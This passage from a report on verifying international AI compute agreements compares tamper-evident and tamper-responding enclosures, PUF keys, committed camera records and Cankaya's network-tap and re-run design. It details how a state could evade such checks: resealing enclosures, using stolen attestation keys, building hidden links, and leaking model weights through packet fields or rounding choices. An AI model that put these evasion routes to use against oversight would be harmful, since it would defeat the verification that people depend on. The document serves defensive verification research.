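A tamper-evident enclosure suits an agreement in which inspectors want to know what a country has already done. It deters a state that would cheat only if it expected to go undetected. A good seal provides lasting traces of tampering, and in the earlier example of 100 altered processors, such traces raised an inspection's chance of finding any of them from 1% to 87%.

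Tamper evidence does not stop a state that no longer minds being caught. If an agreement allowed accelerators to run only approved models, a government could withdraw, break every seal and run whatever it liked. To enforce a promise about future use, the enclosure has to respond to a break-in before the intruder reaches the guarantee processor.

Such an enclosure could have a fine conducting mesh in its walls. Cutting or drilling the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and a battery keeps the sensors working if someone cuts the power. A tamper response can protect secrets by erasing keys and data, but to prevent use it has to disable the accelerator permanently. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to do that. Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip, and these could be added to existing designs. Tiny one-way switches throughout the silicon could make it unusable,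 but the manufacturer would have to build them in. A more experimental idea is a reactive coating that burns the chip. With any of these methods, a false alarm would destroy a working accelerator.

Both kinds of enclosure protect only keys created after the enclosure is closed. An operator who tapped a server's memory before inspectors sealed the server in would still have a valid key, so the hardware would have to generate new keys inside the closed enclosure.

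### Keys made from the enclosure itself

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from small, accidental differences between manufactured objects. Chips often use the pattern of 0s and 1s that certain memory cells settle into when the power comes on. An enclosure could use the electrical properties of the mesh in its walls.

In a simplified example, a chip measures four wires in the wall of its enclosure, gets 7, 2, 9 and 4, and hashes 7294 to produce its key. A drill damages the third wire, which now measures 3. The hash of 7234 is an unrelated key, so the chip can no longer sign valid certificates or decrypt its data. The enclosure needs no battery for this, because the key isn't stored anywhere while the power is off.

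While the chip is using the key, the key exists in ordinary form on wires and in registers, where a microscopic probe or a laser might read it. For the same reason, a PUF inside Intel's processor wouldn't have stopped TEE.fail, which captured the traces that a key left in main memory during signing. A PUF in the enclosure would help only if the walls also surrounded the memory modules, so that nobody could fit an interposer without damaging the walls.

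Petrie and Aarne point out two other limits. Deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond within milliseconds. And if the PUF is meant to disable a stolen accelerator by locking its firmware, one employee of the manufacturer could defeat the lock everywhere by leaking an unlocked copy.

### How good are seals and enclosures?

The best evidence comes from small security devices, such as those that banks use to hold keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about their defences, and a government that had defeated them would probably keep quiet. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can likely compromise the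 best current enclosures, but they can't say how much it would cost to compromise each additional device.

An AI accelerator is also much harder to enclose than a bank's security device, because a single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Air cooling needs openings, which an attacker could use. A metal-coated foam might let air through while blocking straight paths for tools, and radio signals could be used to detect whether the foam had moved. Researchers have built an enclosure that detects intrusion by radio, but tested it only with metal probes. The company TamperSec is working on enclosures designed for AI hardware.

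Repairs are another difficulty with sealed hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses Meta's training records to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of GPU use. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have a failure about once a month, and a site with 10,000 GPUs would have one every five hours. The operator could install spare GPUs and leave the broken ones sealed in. Otherwise, someone at the larger site would have to open an enclosure almost five times a day.

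Imperfect seals can still be useful against large-scale cheating. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals could apparently be broken, but doubt that anyone could do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a team has a 95% chance of opening and resealing an enclosure without leaving any trace an inspector would recognise, and inspectors examine every enclosure.

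| Enclosures opened | Chance of no visible trace, at 95% each | At 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 51% | 99% |
| 1,250 | Practically zero | 29% |

A mediocre seal would almost certainly expose a state that tampered with all 1,250 servers at Gloria Z's example site. If the state tampered with only 13, the number that matters under a strict treaty, it would have an even chance of escaping detection, and practising on copies of the seal would improve that chance considerably.

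### Cameras and records that an outsider can check

Harack and colleagues propose that both sides install a data centre's cameras and other sensors together and monitor them continuously, as in some nuclear agreements, so that the cameras are useful to a foreign inspector. Ordinary and infrared cameras, microphones, radar and vibration sensors could overlap, so that an intruder would have to deceive them all. They would detect someone opening a server but not what the chips were computing.

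The prover can keep each camera recording and immediately send the verifier its hash, so the verifier doesn't have to watch the footage. The hash is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the content without revealing it. If the verifier later asks for a recording, only the original file will match the hash, so the operator couldn't rewrite the records after an attack without being detected. Harack and colleagues suggest such commitments for data from sensors in a data centre, and door logs could work the same way. But a hash can't show that a camera was pointing at the right rack, so inspectors would also have to check the equipment.

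Cankaya would go further and continuously record who enters the building and which devices they touch. Some of his sensors would send the verifier only an alarm. Repairs would need closer supervision, and Harack and colleagues say an inspector may have to watch whenever someone replaces a chip. Cankaya suggests using teams of inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another, to make them harder to recruit as spies.

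These sensors could also reveal an honest prover's secrets. Harack and colleagues note that measuring a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can leak data even from confidential computing. Recording the exact time of a sudden noise or electrical pulse could help locate a secret military site. Averaging the power measurements reduces the first risk, and the parties could analyse sensitive readings without showing them to the verifier.

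### Can two rivals trust the same chip?

Seals and cameras do not help if the guarantee processor left the factory with a hidden flaw, so Cankaya advises researchers to give much lower priority to processors that two rival states could both trust.

One of his reasons is that a factory can sabotage a chip in a way inspectors can hardly see. Chip makers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Researchers have shown that a factory can create a hardware trojan, a deliberately hidden weakness, just by changing the dopants in some transistors. The chip has no extra parts and its layout matches the design. According to Cankaya, even an electron microscope will almost never reveal the change.

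This weakens one of FlexHEG's safeguards. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing the guarantee processor's published design with scans of randomly chosen chips, but a scan of the layout would miss altered dopants. As an alternative, they propose field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture, so a saboteur in the factory can't know which part of the chip will do what.

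In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to detect tampering from design through manufacture. They found that no single method gives enough protection and recommended several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

Cankaya's other reason comes from the experience of nuclear inspectors. An inspector can measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a warhead, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. Laboratories therefore tried to build electronics that take the measurement and show only yes or no. The host fears that the device will leak the secrets, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show yes.

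Two of these systems, CIVET and TRIS, processed the sensitive data in isolation and limited what inspectors could see. But Cankaya concludes that after three decades, researchers haven't produced mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about simple parts. They agree that nobody can check the complete structure of a leading chip without destroying it. But a chip that only has to monitor a cable can be much cruder, and rival states might be able to produce it together in an older factory.

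### Fingerprints of the traffic

Cankaya's own design does not need a shared chip. He calls it a working draft of his current best idea and invites specialists to find its mistakes. It would use existing kinds of components and could be added to AI hardware already in service. He hopes its cost can stay below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

The accelerators are divided into groups of perhaps a few hundred, and each group can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. The process then runs as follows:

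1. A network tap on each cable copies the passing traffic. It computes a hash of every batch of packets and sends the verifier only the hashes.
2. The prover stores the traffic, or whatever is needed to reproduce it, along with a list of the jobs that each batch belonged to.
3. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching traffic to a small, isolated group of computers inside its own data centre.
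4. At least three sets of machines receive the same data. The prover trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes and repeats the computation.
5. If all the results agree, both sides receive a short verdict. If they differ, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The prover doesn't have to trust the verifier's tap, because it can check everything the tap sends. An optical splitter, little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives the prover a copy of the outgoing signal. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares them with the tap's. The prover's equipment also retransmits the signal at times it chooses, to stop the tap from hiding a message in the timing or colour of the light. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes came through unchanged.

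Repeating the work takes powerful GPUs, which neither side can fully vouch for. Cankaya proposes pairing them with a very simple trusted device that holds the prover's claimed answer. The device gives the GPUs only the inputs and compares the answers itself, so a sabotaged GPU has no access to the claimed answer and can't fake a match.

Hashing has a problem also seen in the attacks on encrypted memory, since the same text always produces the same hash. If each hash covered a single token (a word or part of a word), the verifier could hash the 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance, then look up the prover's hashes to read its messages. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this by hashing more text at a time. A batch of 100 packets has far too many possible combinations for the verifier to try.

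One calculation puts a year's outgoing traffic from a site with 100,000 GPUs at 1,260 petabytes at most. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The real cost should be much lower, because the calculation assumes wasteful formatting and no compression.

The verifier can check just a small random sample of the batches. If 1% of the batches contain something the prover can't explain, the chance that 300 random checks miss them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If only 0.1% do, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of missing them all. Cankaya likewise thinks the method becomes useful at hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period.

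Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers, because they would let the prover demonstrate a result without showing the data to any of the verifier's machines. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 300 such checks would take about 2.8 days. But these proofs work with whole numbers and don't yet reproduce the exact rounding of an AI chip.

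### What is a stolen key worth here?

Suppose the operator from the earlier example, who has 13 stolen Intel keys, again wants to pass off three months of secret training as chat. A forged quote won't help under Cankaya's design, because the verifier doesn't use quotes.

The verifier already has three months of hashes, which the tap recorded as the traffic went by. A chat invented afterwards won't match them. A chat that the operator prepared in advance and sent through the tap must still give the same answers when the verifier's machines rerun it, so somebody must have run the model. If the operator uses the monitored GPUs for this, they have less time for the secret training. The stolen Intel key doesn't help with any of these steps.

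The taps may sign their hashes with their own keys, and an operator might steal one. But the verifier also expects the hashes to arrive over a particular guarded cable. To use a stolen key, the operator would have to replace the tap or cut into the cable unnoticed, then supply false hashes that pass later checks. Cankaya doesn't want signing keys or seals to be the only defence.

This also changes what the guards have to watch. Gloria Z's example site has 1,250 servers with at least eight memory modules each, so there are at least 10,000 sockets where someone could fit an interposer. With 250 GPUs in each group, the same site would have 40 groups, with taps on the cables leading out of them. The building would still need guards, but the operator could no longer rewrite the record by spending a few minutes alone with a memory module.

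### Hidden links and sums that don't repeat

The design fails if data can leave by a route without a tap. An operator might add a cable, hide a radio transmitter or send signals through the power lines. Inspectors can look for extra cables, while filters, metal enclosures and deliberate radio noise can weaken radio and power-line signals. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden links below a few thousand bits a second is much more achievable than blocking every bit. At 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak.

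An operator could also hide secret messages in permitted traffic, using packet fields that can hold almost any number. Cankaya and colleagues propose overwriting these fields with random numbers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two with XOR, so neither side can choose the result.

The model's own answers are a bigger problem, because a GPU's results can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A difference this small can occasionally change a language model's next word. A verifier that accepts slightly different answers as rounding errors lets the operator choose among them, and each choice can carry part of a hidden message.

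Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token if the verifier uses the best published checks. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough for the operator to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which every GPU is fully occupied and the operator controls every answer.

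The leak would disappear if the re-run could reproduce each answer exactly. Cankaya argues that this is possible if the prover records the type of chip, the software, how the work was divided and how many requests the GPU handled together. He has reproduced a small model's rounding in software, but the program is a proof of concept that he hasn't optimised for speed.

Training is harder to monitor than chat. Accelerators exchange huge amounts of data during training, so the monitored group might have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle much faster internal links. A secret run inside the group might also produce very little outside traffic until somebody tried to remove the model.

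To deal with this, the verifier could ask the prover to fill the machines' memory with random data, leaving no room for a secret model, and then demand randomly chosen pieces of that data. Cankaya estimates that clearing the working memory of a whole group of machines would take tens of minutes, and clearing its solid-state drives would take hours. The verifier also has to know that the answers came from that machine and not another nearby. Measuring the response time might show this, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

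The taps have had little practical testing. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation at about 39 million bits a second, whereas a single data-centre link can carry 100 billion. They point to existing equipment that handles each task at full speed, and expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Their draft does not settle how to install the taps securely, where to put the verifier's end of the link or how to investigate a disagreement. The isolated computers also need stricter protection than the rest of the site, because the verifier's own machines handle the prover's weights there and even a few leaked bits could matter.

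### Two sources of commitments

Harack and colleagues had already proposed a similar division between recording the work and checking it later. Their aim, which they call verifiable confidential computing, is to let a prover keep its computations secret and still prove exactly what they were. The prover's data centre produces cryptographic commitments to its code and data. The prover later takes the originals to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together. Software there checks the originals against the commitments and the agreed rules, and only the verdict leaves the neutral data centre.

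The two approaches in their report differ in where the commitments come from. In one, the prover's processors produce them through confidential computing, the technology that the bus attacks broke. The chips are already on sale, but an operator with a stolen key could sign a commitment to harmless data while the GPUs worked on something else. The neutral data centre would check the harmless data and find nothing wrong. Harack and colleagues published in July 2025, three months before TEE.fail, but they did assume that inspectors would check the hardware and monitor it continuously for physical attacks. TEE.fail shows how heavily this approach depends on that assumption.

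In Harack and colleagues' other approach, network equipment commits to the traffic, much as Cankaya's taps do. A stolen processor key doesn't let anyone change those commitments. They think such equipment might take as little as several months of focused work, though they say its cost and difficulty at full scale need more research.

They also suggest using both approaches together. An operator would then have to forge the processor's statement and make it agree with the traffic that passed through the network equipment, so one stolen key would no longer be enough. Attestation would still be useful as a second source of evidence.

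The neutral data centre's machines also rely on confidential computing, so anyone who could tap them might read both sides' secrets. Guarding the site would therefore matter as much as securing its chips. Cankaya instead keeps the data in the prover's building, which avoids moving it but requires a secure room at every site. Harack and colleagues warn that their scheme can't by itself verify work that AI systems do using the internet or other outside tools.

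| Design | Physical assumptions | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG with a tamper-evident enclosure | Inspectors can examine the enclosures, and the keys were created after sealing | Proposal, with an early prototype that measures power | A state may open a few enclosures unnoticed, and both sides must trust the guarantee processor |
| FlexHEG with a tamper-responding enclosure | Sensors react before an intruder reaches the guarantee processor | Sold for small security devices, but not yet adapted to the heat and size of AI hardware | States can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and false alarms destroy hardware |
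| Jointly installed cameras and committed records | Sensors cover every entrance and server, and inspectors check them | Most of the equipment exists | Cannot reveal a key stolen before installation |
| Confidential computing with a neutral data centre | Nobody can tap the processors at either site | Chips on sale, neutral data centre still to be built | A stolen key allows false commitments |
| Network commitments with a neutral data centre | All traffic passes through the inspected equipment | Needs research and development | Hidden links, and unknown cost at full scale |
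| Cankaya's taps and re-runs on each side's machines | Guarded wiring, no hidden links and a secure room at each site | Working draft, with no hardware demonstration of the whole system | Data can hide in answers that re-runs don't reproduce exactly |
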